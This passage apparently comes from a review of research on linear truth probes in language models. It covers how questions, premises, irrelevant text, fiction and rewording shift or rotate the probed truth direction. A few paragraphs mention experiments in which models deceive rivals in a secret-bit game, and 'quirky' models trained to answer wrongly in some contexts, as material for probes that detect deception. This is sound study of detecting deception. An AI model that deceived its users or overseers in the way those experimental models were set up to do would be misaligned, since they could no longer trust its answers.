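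Frozen probes can also fail in particular layers when the prompt contains no question about truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained a truth probe on plain text and applied it to similar statements in a chat template, which adds markers showing who is speaking. In a Llama model, the probe performed at chance in layers 24 to 30 but worked again in deeper layers, so the researchers took their readings at layer 56. At that layer, the template changed the offset of the scores but not the direction. Testing only layer 27 would have suggested that the truth direction didn't carry over to the chat format.

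### Better transfer, but not for hard statements

For simple facts, retrained probes worked about equally well under all five prompts. Adding the question helped more with transfer between tasks. Probes trained on arithmetic classified simple facts almost perfectly with the question, but only to a limited extent without it. At layer 25, the AUROC of the probe trained on one-step arithmetic rose from 0.96 to 1.0. That probe had little room to improve, so the larger gains must have come from the probes trained on two-step and three-step arithmetic.

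This seems odd because those probes did poorly on their own tasks. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic had an AUROC of only about 0.65 on three-step arithmetic. It can still learn a useful direction if the model classifies some of the sums correctly and encodes the result in the same way as it does for facts. That signal would be too weak to separate true sums from false ones reliably, but strong enough over hundreds of examples for the probe to learn the direction.

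The gain varied between models. In the Gemma models, the question mainly helped probes trained on counting tasks, rather than those trained on arithmetic, to classify simple facts. Poulis and colleagues caution that the effect may depend on the model family. In both families, however, probes trained on harder statements became better at classifying easier ones. The question's wording also made some difference, as asking about an "arithmetic expression" produced weaker transfer to facts than the more general questions did.

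The question also delayed the truth signal until later layers for arithmetic and the counting tasks, and it could lower the signal's peak. Someone measuring only one middle layer could therefore conclude that the question had weakened the signal, even if a later layer showed the opposite.

Statements that were hard for the probes stayed hard under every prompt, in all four models. A probe trained on counting over two cities was almost perfect on that task, but had an AUROC of only about 0.6 on lists of five. Training directly on lists of five gave about 0.8 at best. Poulis and colleagues also tried lists of three and four, and found that performance dropped at three cities and fell little further at four and five. With two cities, the model can often judge the statement without counting, since "exactly 2" is true whenever both cities are in the country. It has to count once there are three,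 which seems to be why the probe does worse.

Poulis and colleagues suggest that truth directions work mainly for statements that a model can check by recalling facts, and fail when the model has to hold intermediate results. But they didn't measure how well the models answered, so their results can't show whether the model never reached a judgment or reached one that a linear probe can't detect.

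### Which part of the prompt turns the direction

Unlike a bare statement, a correctness prompt begins with a question and ends with "Answer" and a colon instead of a full stop. Poulis and colleagues changed each of these three parts separately. Replacing the colon with a full stop made little difference, so the punctuation isn't the cause.

They then kept the question but removed "Answer" altogether, so that the prompt ended with the statement. This brought the direction back into close alignment with the one for bare statements. This control is the most informative in the paper because the question came before the statement. If a request to judge the statement were enough to change how the model encodes truth, the change should have shown up at the final full stop.

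The control prompts that replaced the question with random words or "Read the following sentence." still ended with "Answer:". The truth directions found with these prompts also had low cosine similarity to the bare-statement direction in most layers, though not as low as when the prompt asked about correctness.

| Text before the statement | Prompt ends with the statement | Prompt ends with "Answer:" |
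|---|---|---|
| None | Reference direction | Not tested |
| Random words or "Read the following sentence." | Not tested | Low cosine |
| "Is the following correct?" | High cosine | Lowest cosine |

*Cosine with the bare-statement direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from Poulis and colleagues.*

Much of the change in the truth direction therefore comes from reading the activations at a point where the model is preparing an answer. The question increases the change there but has little effect at the end of the statement. This weakens the paper's broader conclusion that instructions to assess truth change the geometry of truth, since the instruction alone barely changed it. The one obvious missing control is a bare statement followed by "Answer:", which would show how much that word alone changes the direction.

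The result for the question without "Answer" is good evidence that the truth direction is stable at the end of the statement. It doesn't show whether the signal there becomes stronger, because a cosine doesn't measure size. Poulis and colleagues also don't report how well probes transfer between tasks at that point, so it's unclear whether the benefit for transfer requires the word "Answer".

### What a probe reads just before an answer

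Marks and Tegmark had already found that these two positions differ, although both affected the verdict in their swapping experiment. When they converted LLaMA-2-13B's activations at the last token of the prompt directly into words, the most probable were "true", "True" and "TRUE". This later position therefore encodes the model's prediction, while the earlier one seems to hold information about the statement, which the model uses to make that prediction.

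A probe trained at "Answer:" might detect either whether the statement is true or what the model is about to answer, the same ambiguity that Jayabahu found in probes trained only on conversations with allies. Two findings make it less likely that the probe detects only the word the model is about to write. First, the directions for the "TRUE or FALSE" question and the yes-or-no questions were closely aligned, although the expected words differ. They may still share something, since "True" and "Yes" both express agreement. Second, in a version of the secret-bit game where the answer was the digit itself, Jayabahu removed the direction the model uses to choose between the two digits and then retrained the probes. The AUROC on conversations with rivals barely changed in one model, from 0.998 to 0.997, and stayed at 0.000 in another whose probe ranked the bit backwards. So the probes didn't depend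 on that direction, though they could still have detected the model's decision in some other form.

The result also depends on the layer. In the codebook version of the game, the same kind of probe that ranked the bit backwards in late layers could read it perfectly in some earlier ones, even when the model was deceiving a rival. All these readings came from the position just before the answer, so that position can carry information about truth in layers before the answer becomes dominant. If correctness questions work the same way, probing the middle layers is safer, although those layers may be too early for arithmetic.

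Adarsh and colleagues compared truth vectors from prompts with and without an extra passage, and their results also support the idea that position matters. They always took their readings at the last token of a prompt that asked for a reply. The vectors were nearly at right angles in early layers and then converged, coming closest near layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though they never became identical. This evidence is only indirect because the added text was a passage rather than a question, but it shows that the directions can converge despite a longer prompt when the reading position plays the same role in both prompts.

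### How topics can agree while the direction turns

*Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models* found that a correctness question makes the truth directions of different topics more alike. With the question, even the least similar pair of topics had a cosine of 0.73, higher than the 0.70 of the most similar pair without it. This is compatible with the results above, because a question can turn each topic's direction by almost 90 degrees and still bring the directions closer to one another.

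The two results compare different things. One compares topics with each other under the same prompt, and the other compares the same topic under two prompts. Let b_i be the truth direction for topic i with bare statements and q_i the direction for that topic with the question. They could have this form:

b_i = √0.46 · u + √0.54 · s_i

q_i = √0.79 · v + √0.21 · r_i

Here u is the part that all topics share when the statements are bare, and v is the part they share when the question is added. The vectors s_i and r_i are specific to topic i. If all of these vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the cosine between any two topics is 0.46 with bare statements and 0.79 with the question, matching the averages that Zhang, Yu and their colleagues measured. But the cosine between b_i and q_i is 0 for every topic, so each direction has turned at right angles to where it was,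 even though the directions are now closer to one another.

No study discussed here has measured both sets of cosines in one model. Zhang and colleagues used differences of means in the final layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat and placed their simple question after the statement. Poulis and colleagues used logistic regression at every layer of newer models and placed the question before the statement. Both groups read the model's activations at the end of the longer prompt, where the model was about to respond, so the increased agreement between topics may also depend on that position.

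The controls suggest that preparing to answer accounts for much of the rotation in the truth direction, while being asked to judge correctness makes probes transfer better between tasks. When random words or "Read the following sentence." came before the statement and "Answer:" came after it, the direction still rotated, but probes transferred between tasks about as well as they did with bare statements. Transfer improved only with the questions about correctness.

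A probe trained with one correctness question has a good chance of working with another if it reads at the same point. A probe trained on bare statements should read at the end of the statement, whether or not a question comes first.

That advice holds only for short statements in models of up to 9 billion parameters, and it assumes that the last token of the statement is a good place to look. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) disputes this assumption. A model may represent the truth of a claim at the word that settles it, and some of that information may be lost by the full stop. The paper also finds that probes trained on the last token confidently classify words such as "the" and "city" near the start of a sentence, before the sentence has claimed anything. Poulis and colleagues read only the last token, so if the question strengthened a signal earlier in the statement,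 they would miss it.

They also didn't test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Such a model could count the German cities one by one and then read the total from its own text, which would make the counting task more like recall. It is unknown whether a truth direction would then appear at the end of the written steps, and whether it would match the one for bare statements.

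## How do other sentences in the prompt move the truth signal?

Almost any text placed before a statement changes a probe's truth rating of that statement, even if the text is unrelated. In the closest comparison so far, irrelevant sentences often changed the rating about as much as relevant ones. This gives a baseline for truth-promoting prompts, which also add text. Poulis and colleagues provided part of this baseline with their control prompts but deliberately left out premises, which are sentences that bear on whether the statement is true.

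### When the signal should move

A good truth signal should show some of these changes. Suppose a model is unsure whether the main function of a tree's trunk is to provide support. If the prompt first states that the trunk holds the tree up, the model has a reason to rate the claim higher, so the update is warranted. If the prompt instead contains a string of random letters and the rating still changes, the signal is unstable. In general, P(h | q) can differ from P(h) when the premise q is relevant to the claim h, but the two should be equal when q is irrelevant.

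How far a premise should move the truth signal depends on whether the task requires factual correctness or faithfulness to a given text, a distinction made in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. A model that summarises a passage, for example, should repeat the passage's factual errors. A probe that follows the passage would help check the summary, but it would be misleading if used to check the facts.

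Neither kind of truth-promoting prompt provides evidence about the statement. For example, "Is the above statement correct?" gives the model no reason to think the claim about tree trunks is true or false. If adding the question changes which statements a probe rates as true, the evidence doesn't justify that change. The change may still be an improvement if the question makes the model's judgment easier to detect.

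### Relevant, denied, unrelated and scrambled premises

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured both kinds of change in four open models: Llama2-7b, Llama2-13b, OLMo-7B, and the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-7B. Most of their results come from EntailmentBank, a set of school science questions, each paired with sentences that imply the right answer. Each prompt gives a question with two possible answers, then one or more premises, and finally a claim that one of the answers is correct. The premises come in several versions.

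| Version | Example of a premise | Label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | | |
| Affirmed | A trunk is a part of a tree for supporting the tree. | correct |
| Negated | A trunk is a part of a tree for supporting the tree. | incorrect |
| Unrelated | Role means function. | correct or incorrect |
| Scrambled | Oyniagdvm esmktbg qo i idpv eg ptmxrqog. | correct or incorrect |

The final claim also has two versions, one ending in "correct" and one in "incorrect", and the probe takes the activations at that last word as input. If its outputs are p⁺ for the "correct" version and p⁻ for the "incorrect" one, the rating of the answer is ½(1 + p⁺ − p⁻). The premise effect is the rating with affirmed premises minus the rating with none.

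Suppose the answer "support" gets a rating of 0.50 with no premise, 0.80 with the premise affirmed, 0.60 with it negated, 0.65 with an unrelated premise and 0.40 with a scrambled one. The premise effect is 0.80 − 0.50, or 0.30. The scrambled text moves the rating by 0.10, so its error is 0.10 / 0.30, or 0.33. The unrelated premise moves it by 0.15, so its error is 0.50. An error of 1 would mean that irrelevant text moved the rating as far as the affirmed premise did.

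The negated premise is harder to score because a model could reasonably treat it in two ways. If the model takes the prompt at its word, it has lost a reason to choose "support", so the rating should be no higher than 0.50. The excess of 0.10 gives a face-value error of 0.33. But a model that relies on its own knowledge of trees should ignore the label "incorrect" and keep the rating at 0.80. The drop of 0.20 gives an own-knowledge error of 0.67. These two errors always add up to at least 1, so no model can avoid both, and their balance shows which way the model leans. (One more score adds up the premise effects that go in the wrong direction.)

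The table gives the results for Llama2-7b at the layer where each probe was most accurate. The ratings are averages for answers that follow from the premises.

| What gives the rating | Accuracy | No premise | Affirmed | Negated | Scrambled error | Unrelated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own next word | 80% | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Difference of means, trained without premises | 89% | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
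| Logistic regression, trained without premises | 93% | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Difference of means, trained with premises | 89% | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Logistic regression, trained with premises | 96% | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

*Results on EntailmentBank, from Schouten and colleagues.*

Relevant premises clearly moved the probe's ratings in the right direction. Although the logistic-regression probe was trained without premises, its average rating rose from 0.50 to 0.78 for answers that followed from the premises and fell to 0.24 for answers that conflicted with them. Schouten and colleagues looked for a layer where a probe was accurate but unaffected by the premises, and didn't find one. A truth probe therefore picks up a judgment that already takes the rest of the prompt into account, rather than a fixed store of the model's beliefs.

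Irrelevant premises also had a large effect. For the same probe, scrambled text moved the rating about as far as the real premise did. Training on prompts with premises roughly halved that error, probably because the probe could then learn to discount the changes that any preceding sentence causes. Schouten and colleagues also compared the probabilities the model gave to "correct" and "incorrect" as the next word (first row of the table) and found errors of about the same size. The instability is therefore at least partly in the model, so a better probe may not remove it.

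The truth signal was no steadier in Llama2-13b, a larger model. Logistic regression trained without premises had a scrambled error of 1.80, and the model's own next word had an error of 1.38. Training with premises again helped, lowering the probe's error to 0.54. Choosing a layer by accuracy alone can mean choosing one where the probe is unstable. Probes trained without premises on Llama2-13b had their lowest overall errors at layer 9, where they were at most 63% accurate, and much higher errors at layers 17 to 21, where they were at least 93% accurate.

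These error scores probably overstate the instability somewhat. They are ratios, so when a real premise barely moves the rating, even a small change caused by random letters produces a high score. The "irrelevant" premises also weren't entirely irrelevant. Even the scrambled ones came with the words "is correct" or "is incorrect", and the probe read the activations at one of those words. Part of the measured effect may therefore be a reaction to words about correctness rather than to random text, which would matter for correctness questions because they contain similar words.

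### When the model ignores the word "incorrect"

Schouten and colleagues also used SNLI, a dataset of picture captions. The model can't see the pictures, so it has only the information in the prompt. A prompt might say that a picture shows four children playing in some water and then claim that the children are wet.

The label on the premise mattered much less here than for science questions, which is surprising because the model has knowledge of its own about science. For logistic regression trained with premises on Llama2-7b, claims that followed from the description had an average rating of 0.90 when the description was labeled correct, 0.81 when it was labeled incorrect, and 0.51 when there was no description. On EntailmentBank, the ratings were 0.92, 0.60 and 0.50. The probe may partly detect how well the claim fits the description, whatever the label. For example, "The children are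 wet" fits a description of children in water, even when the prompt labels it an incorrect description of the picture.

The unrelated captions in this dataset are a poor test of instability because Schouten and colleagues took them from other pictures but presented them as descriptions of the same one. If a prompt describes a picture as a man walking by a corner market, that is good evidence against the claim that it shows a person being affectionate to a dog. The scrambled captions are a fairer test, and the same probe's errors were lower with them, at 0.57 compared with 0.72 for the unrelated captions.

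Instruction tuning made OLMo-7B's later layers more sensitive to whether the prompt called a premise correct or incorrect. Schouten and colleagues conclude that such training makes a model more likely to treat earlier assertions in the prompt as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation. Results from base models may therefore not apply to chat models, which most studies of truth-promoting prompts use.

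### Moving a premise along the truth direction

Rewording a premise changes many things at once, so to isolate the truth direction, Schouten and colleagues kept the wording fixed and changed the activations. In Llama2-13b, they took affirmed premises and shifted the activations at the word "correct" and the following full stop towards "false" in layers 8 to 14. The shift was as long as the distance between the average true and average false statement. They then measured the final answer's rating along the same direction.

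Answers that followed from the premises got lower ratings, and answers that conflicted with them got higher ones. A shift that merely carried over to later tokens would have lowered every rating, so the model seems to use a premise's position on the truth direction to work out what follows from it.

However, the largest change was only about ten percentage points, whereas affirming the premises had raised the ratings in this model by roughly 20 to 40 points at the layers where the probes were most accurate. Most of a premise's influence must therefore act in some other way, or through layers and tokens that the intervention didn't change. Logistic-regression directions had less effect than difference-of-means ones, as Marks and Tegmark had found when they tried to change a model's verdict.

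### How a passage changes the direction and its length

Schouten and colleagues measured how far ratings moved, but not whether the truth direction had turned. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma measured how far it turned in four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The claims they tested came from fact-checking sites, film synopses, law and general knowledge, and each had a relevant passage that could be included in the prompt or left out.

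In Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors with and without the passage started nearly at right angles, began to converge around layer 9, and were closest near layer 15. Mistral-Nemo-12B showed the same pattern. In the two smaller models, the angle began to fall only around layers 14 to 16 and reached its minimum between layers 20 and 25. After the minimum, the angle mostly levelled off, but in three of the models it grew again for political claims and for passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training. Contradictory passages consistently produced larger angles than passages that agreed with the model's knowledge, as we would expect if the models were updating for good reason.

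The angle never reached zero, but that alone doesn't show that the passage changed the truth direction. Adarsh and colleagues calculated the angle for each claim separately and then averaged. Suppose each claim's vector is the sum of a part d, which all claims share, and an unrelated part of the same length, which changes when the passage is added. If all these parts are at right angles to one another, then

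cos θ = |d|² / (|d|² + |d|²) = ½,

so the average angle is 60 degrees even though the shared direction hasn't moved at all.

The passages usually made the vectors slightly longer. At Llama's last layer, the ratio of the squared length with the passage to the squared length without it ranged from 1.01 for political claims to 1.34 for passages that agreed with the model's knowledge. A ratio of 1.34 means the vector was only about 16% longer. In the other models, the ratio ranged from 0.85 to 1.26 at the last layer, but it was almost always above 1 in the middle layers.

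To separate the effect of relevance from that of text length, Adarsh and colleagues replaced the passages with random characters, random words, grammatical nonsense, random Wikipedia text, and passages belonging to other claims. In the two larger models, relevant passages generally turned the vectors further than irrelevant text did. The extra turn in Llama was 12 to 14 degrees for political claims and 13 to 22 degrees for contradictory passages. But for claims about geography, the turn from random characters was within 3 degrees of the turn from the relevant passage, and for one set of legal claims, random characters turned the vectors 10 degrees further than the relevant text. In the two smaller models, relevance more often added to the vectors' length than to their rotation. Adarsh and colleagues suggest that smaller models have fewer dimensions in which to keep different contexts apart,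 but they don't test this.

It is doubtful how much of this concerns truth, because every prompt told the model which answer to give. For a true claim, the vector is the activation when the model is about to support the claim minus the activation when it is about to refute it. For a false claim, the subtraction is reversed. Relabelling a claim from true to false would therefore flip both of its vectors, with and without the passage, but would not change the angle between them or the ratio of their lengths. The angle and ratio thus measure how a passage changes the contrast between supporting and refuting a claim, which may or may not match the contrast between true and false statements.

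### When something else is more prominent than truth

The probes discussed so far were trained with labels. Unsupervised probes such as CCS are trained without them, so an added sentence can change what they detect as well as shift their scores. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* demonstrates this with film reviews, which the probe should sort into positive and negative. The experiments used Chinchilla-70B, a Google DeepMind model, and two smaller models.

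In the first experiment, each prompt ended with a random word, either "Banana" or "Shed". On Chinchilla, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, sorted the prompts perfectly by the random word. Two simpler methods, one that finds the direction of greatest variation and one that sorts activations into two clusters, also detected the word.

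Adding an opinion to the prompt had the same effect. The new prompts introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and stated at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. The unsupervised probes then predicted Alice's opinion and failed to predict the review's actual sentiment. Not all of this should count as instability, because an expert's opinion is evidence about a review, and nothing in the prompt indicated that Alice's was random. The researchers also point out that the probes may have detected only whether "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matched the word Alice had used, rather than tracking her opinion.

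A subtler version of the prompt described Alice as someone who dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong answer when a text is about a company, but it did not include her opinion on the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answer on texts about companies, while classifying other topics well. The two simpler methods mostly gave the right answers here.

The added text made Alice's opinion more prominent in Chinchilla's activations but did not erase the information about the reviews. Plots still showed separate groups for positive and negative reviews within the larger groups for Alice's opinion, and logistic regression trained on labels worked well throughout. An instruction-tuned model showed a clear effect only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times. Misleading text doesn't always reduce CCS's accuracy, which stayed about the same when Burns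 and colleagues put wrongly answered questions in front of their prompts.

The last of these experiments comes close to testing a truth-promoting prompt. The researchers added an instruction to TruthfulQA questions to interpret each question literally, research the answer carefully and avoid common myths. In another version, they attributed the instruction to a "Professor Smith". Both versions made the unsupervised probes more accurate on Chinchilla, and true and false answers formed somewhat clearer clusters. The researchers argue that this counts against the probes, because a detector of knowledge shouldn't depend on such wording. That seems too strict, because whether an answer in TruthfulQA is true often depends on taking the question literally. The result also suggests that a detailed instruction about accuracy can make the truth signal more prominent, but the evidence comes mainly from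 Chinchilla. The other two models showed less systematic differences.

Later work hasn't solved the underlying problem. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested old and new methods for steering models towards the truth on tasks that people can't check, and none reliably did well on all three of its challenges. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) had more encouraging results with models trained to give wrong answers in certain contexts. Probes in the middle layers, trained with or without labels, generalised from truthful examples to untruthful ones. So a context can change what a model writes while probes can still detect a truth signal inside it.

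### A signal that stays still for the wrong reason

A truth signal that doesn't move when the prompt changes isn't necessarily robust. The model may have considered the new text and kept its judgment, or the text may never have affected the activations that the probe reads. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) draws this distinction for models answering users who doubt established science.

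The questions concerned climate change, vaccines and evolution, and the user sounded neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. Cheon measured how often the answers used language that asserts the scientific consensus. When the user was strongly sceptical about climate change, this rate nearly tripled in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.066 to 0.185. It rose by 0.054 in Qwen2.5-7B and by only 0.002 in Mistral-7B, so Mistral looks the steadiest of the three when judged by its answers alone.

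Cheon then trained probes to tell neutral prompts from strongly sceptical ones. At the best layer, the probes were right every time in Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time in Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral largely failed to represent the user's scepticism, rather than resisting it. Mistral's steadiness also didn't last, because after five turns of growing scepticism it asserted the consensus more strongly than at the start, as Llama had done after a single message.

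The evidence does not fully support the conclusion about Mistral. The reported confidence intervals imply only about 50 prompts per model, very few for training a probe on activations with thousands of dimensions. A non-linear probe did even worse, at 46%. Cheon takes this as a sign that there was no hidden structure to find, but with so few prompts it could equally be a sign of overfitting. Mistral's reaction over several turns also shows that it registers scepticism somewhere.

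These probes detected the user's attitude, not a truth signal. A model could represent that attitude without changing its representation of whether the climate is warming, so Cheon's results can't show whether scepticism moves the truth signal in any of the three models.

Long and colleagues found nearly identical average activations under their honesty instruction and their neutral prompt, but this result is ambiguous in the same way. A stable truth signal would be more informative if a second probe, applied to the same token, could distinguish the two prompts. If it couldn't, the instruction might have had no effect at that token, and the signal's stability would reveal little about how a request for honesty affects it.

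## Does the signal survive unfamiliar content, rewording and other kinds of truth?

The truth signal carries over fairly well to new topics and logical forms in ordinary English, but it weakens when a statement contains typing errors, has an unusual word order or is in another language. It is also poor at identifying errors that come from a strong but misleading association. A truth-promoting prompt can make the signal stronger without making it reliable in these cases.

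### Relabelling statements that are neither true nor false

Some sentences look like statements of fact but are neither true nor false in the real world. "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" uses invented names, and "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" comes from a cartoon. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) uses such sentences to test how stable the boundary between true and untrue statements is in a model's activations. Its method, P-StaT, draws on the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's theory that a rational belief should survive small changes in the evidence.

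They first train a probe to separate true statements from everything else, including false, invented and fictional statements and random vectors that don't represent any text. Then they move one group, such as the invented statements, into the "true" class and retrain the probe on the same activations. Finally, they compare how the two probes classify true statements that weren't in the training data. If the original probe classified a statement as true and the new one doesn't, they call this a retraction. They call the opposite change an expansion.

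Suppose there are ten true test statements and the original probe accepts eight. The new probe rejects one of those eight and accepts one of the two that the original missed. The retraction rate is 1/8, or 12.5%, and the expansion rate is 1/2, or 50%.

A made-up example with two numbers per activation shows how relabelling can cause a retraction. A true statement is at (1, −3), a false one at (0, 0) and an invented one at (−1, 3). The original probe uses only the first number and accepts anything above 0.5, so it accepts only the true statement. Once the invented statement is relabelled as true, no linear probe can classify all three correctly. The false statement is halfway between the other two, so its score is the average of theirs and can't fall below the cutoff when both of theirs are above it. If the new probe adds the two numbers, the scores become −2, 0 and 2, so it accepts the invented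 statement and rejects the true one.

Dies and colleagues ran the test on statements about cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. They used the probe from *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, which learns from all the tokens in a statement instead of only the last.

| Group moved into the "true" class | Cities | Medicines | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, with names modelled on real ones | 0.8% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
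| Invented, with names modelled on fictional ones | 0.9% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Fictional | 2.2% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Random vectors | 1.9% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

*Share of accepted true statements that the retrained probe rejects, calculated from the counts in Dies and colleagues for 21 models.*

These rates are low, so the boundary around true statements is fairly firm. An earlier version of the study, with 16 models, found a much larger effect for word meanings. Relabelling the invented statements made the probe reject 47% of the true statements it had accepted, while relabelling fictional statements made it reject 6%. The five models added since then can't explain the drop from 47% to about 5%, because the original 16 still make up most of the sample. Something else in the data or procedure must have changed, so the earlier figure should carry little weight.

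The results also depend heavily on the probe. With a difference-of-means probe, moving the random vectors into the "true" class caused retraction rates of 40% for cities, 54% for medicines and 79% for word meanings. This probe's direction depends on the average of each class, so adding a large group of unrelated points shifts the direction even if true and false statements remain well separated. Dies and colleagues reasonably treat these retractions as a weakness of the probe rather than of the models.

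### Familiar fiction and unfamiliar inventions

Dies and colleagues also tested the models' answers by asking each model to judge true statements, then asking again after a list of statements it was supposed to accept as true. The models often withdrew more of their correct judgments after invented statements than after fictional ones. Lists of 20 or 50 statements gave much the same ranking. A comparison with prompts that listed real facts did too, so the difference doesn't come merely from having a list in the prompt.

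A claim about Norminsk is not evidence about where Paris is, so these changes are unwarranted. Their size can't be compared directly with the probes' low retraction rates, because the model's context includes the added statements only in the output test. A fairer comparison would apply a frozen probe to activations taken after the same lists.

Dies and colleagues propose that unfamiliar content is more disruptive than familiar content. To check which statements are familiar, they measure how well the model predicts the words that carry the content, such as the name of the country:

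Fam(s) = (1/n) Σ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

The sum is over the n tokens in those words, and each term is the probability the model gives to a token after reading everything before it. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average is 0.236 for true city statements, 0.229 for false ones, 0.167 for fictional ones and about 0.02 for invented ones. This measure of familiarity doesn't simply track truth, since false statements score nearly as high as true ones.

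The familiarity explanation fits the models' answers better than it fits the probe results. In the probe test for cities, fictional statements caused more than twice as many retractions as invented ones, and random vectors caused about as many as fictional statements. The expected result, more retractions from invented statements than from fictional ones, appeared only for medicines, where random vectors were as disruptive as invented statements.

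Distance between activations is another possible explanation. In the version with 16 models, the average distance from true city statements was 0.40 for false statements, 0.58 for invented ones and 2.28 for fictional ones. A probe can often relabel a distant group without changing the boundary between nearby groups. Familiarity may explain why fictional statements form a separate group, but they also differ in style, and their names have different letter patterns. The invented names modelled on fictional ones were meant to distinguish between these possibilities. They caused about as many retractions as the other invented names, which is evidence against letter patterns as the main cause, at least for medicines.

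### A graded measure of belief stability

A model might support two statements equally strongly but hold one less securely. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example of a model that supports "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally, but also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. This competing claim makes the belief about Oslo more fragile.

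To measure this, they use a probe that gives each statement three probabilities, for true, false and neither. If "true" is the most probable, they count the statement as a belief. They then collect every statement the model doesn't disbelieve, meaning those for which the most probable label is "true" or "neither". The stability of a belief P is the share of these other statements x that leave P above a threshold t:

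γ(P) = (number of x with Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of x)

The threshold is the lowest probability of truth among the model's beliefs. Another probe estimates Pr(P | x) when the model reads the sentence "Given x, P." If P stays above the threshold for 150 of 200 other statements, γ is 0.75. Unlike P-StaT's probe test, this procedure changes the text the model reads.

γ is harder to interpret because any doubt about x lowers the estimate for P. This happens because the labels used to train the second probe mark a conditional as "neither" when x is false. Suppose P is 90% likely to be true and x is independent of P and 30% likely to be false. A coherent estimate would then be 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, even though x is no reason to doubt P. Differences between domains may therefore partly reflect how sure the model is about x.

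Across 12 instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the median of the models' average stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.74 for word meanings and 0.71 for medicines. The probability of P alone explained 39 to 47% of the variation in stability between statements. Some of the remaining variation was shared between models. After the researchers accounted for P's probability, 99% of the correlations between pairs of models were positive, though the typical correlation was only 0.23 to 0.31. The researchers used the same sentences and the same kind of probe for every model, so the agreement could come partly from the sentences or the method.

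The researchers then tested whether γ predicts how a model responds to challenges. They paired beliefs with similar probabilities but different stabilities, asked the model for a verdict on each and challenged it three times. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and domain. But the effect was small, with a median of 1 to 3 percentage points, and only 11 of the 36 confidence intervals were entirely above zero. Movement also included increases in support for the original answer, so it doesn't always mean that the model yielded to the challenges. The evidence is therefore encouraging but weak. The absolute values of γ also mean little outside this set-up, because another way of estimating the conditional probabilities pushed most scores close to 1, although it ranked the statements similarly.

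### Typing errors, word order and translation

Rewording statements without changing their meaning tests robustness more directly. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos and stray punctuation to statements, reordered them to put the verb last, like Yoda in Star Wars, and translated them into French and Spanish. They also negated the statements, which reverses their truth value. They tested ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, using Azaria and Mitchell's statements and three sets of question-and-answer pairs.

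They retrained the probes on the altered text, so a drop in AUROC can't come from applying a frozen probe to a new kind of sentence.

To compare the alterations on one scale, they measured how unusual each text looks to the model with its perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁))

Here N is the number of tokens. If a model gives every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. Less predictable text has a higher perplexity. Perplexity is only a stand-in for how closely a text resembles the training data. For the OLMo models, whose training data is public, Haller and colleagues found that perplexity agreed well with how often the same word sequences occurred in that data.

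Linear and neural probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements. The AUROC fell as typing errors, punctuation and Yoda's word order raised the statements' perplexity. The other datasets showed the same trend. So did exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form, so the losses weren't confined to facts the model hadn't learned.

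The size of the effect is harder to judge. Haller and colleagues summarise each decline as a "standardised" slope, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor is a correlation, so it can't be lower than −1. They report −1.76 for the neural probe on exam questions in one analysis and −0.53 for the same model, probe and dataset in another. The direction of the trend is consistent, but we can't tell from these slopes how many points AUROC drops with each typing error.

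Unfamiliar wording can't be the whole explanation either. Translation hardly changed perplexity but lowered the AUROC more than perplexity would predict. The model may represent facts less clearly in French and Spanish, or the machine translation may have introduced errors. The signal also wasn't reliably more robust on subjects with more predictable wording, and it declined sharply on some of them, such as high-school US history.

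Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge itself is shallow. That goes further than the evidence, because a model has to recognise a statement before it can assess it. A typing error in "Bhopal" may stop the model from identifying the city without affecting its knowledge of Bhopal. One could separate these explanations by putting errors only in words such as "located" and leaving the names intact.

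Haller and colleagues also gave the model six solved examples and asked whether each statement was true or false. The probability it gave to "true" separated true from false well on the original statements, but became less reliable as perplexity rose, declining more steeply than either probe did (a slope of −0.64, compared with −0.43 and −0.46). Asking about truth therefore didn't protect the model's answers from changes in wording. It might still help a probe. Retraining probes on misspelt statements with and without the question could test this.

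### Truth or recall?

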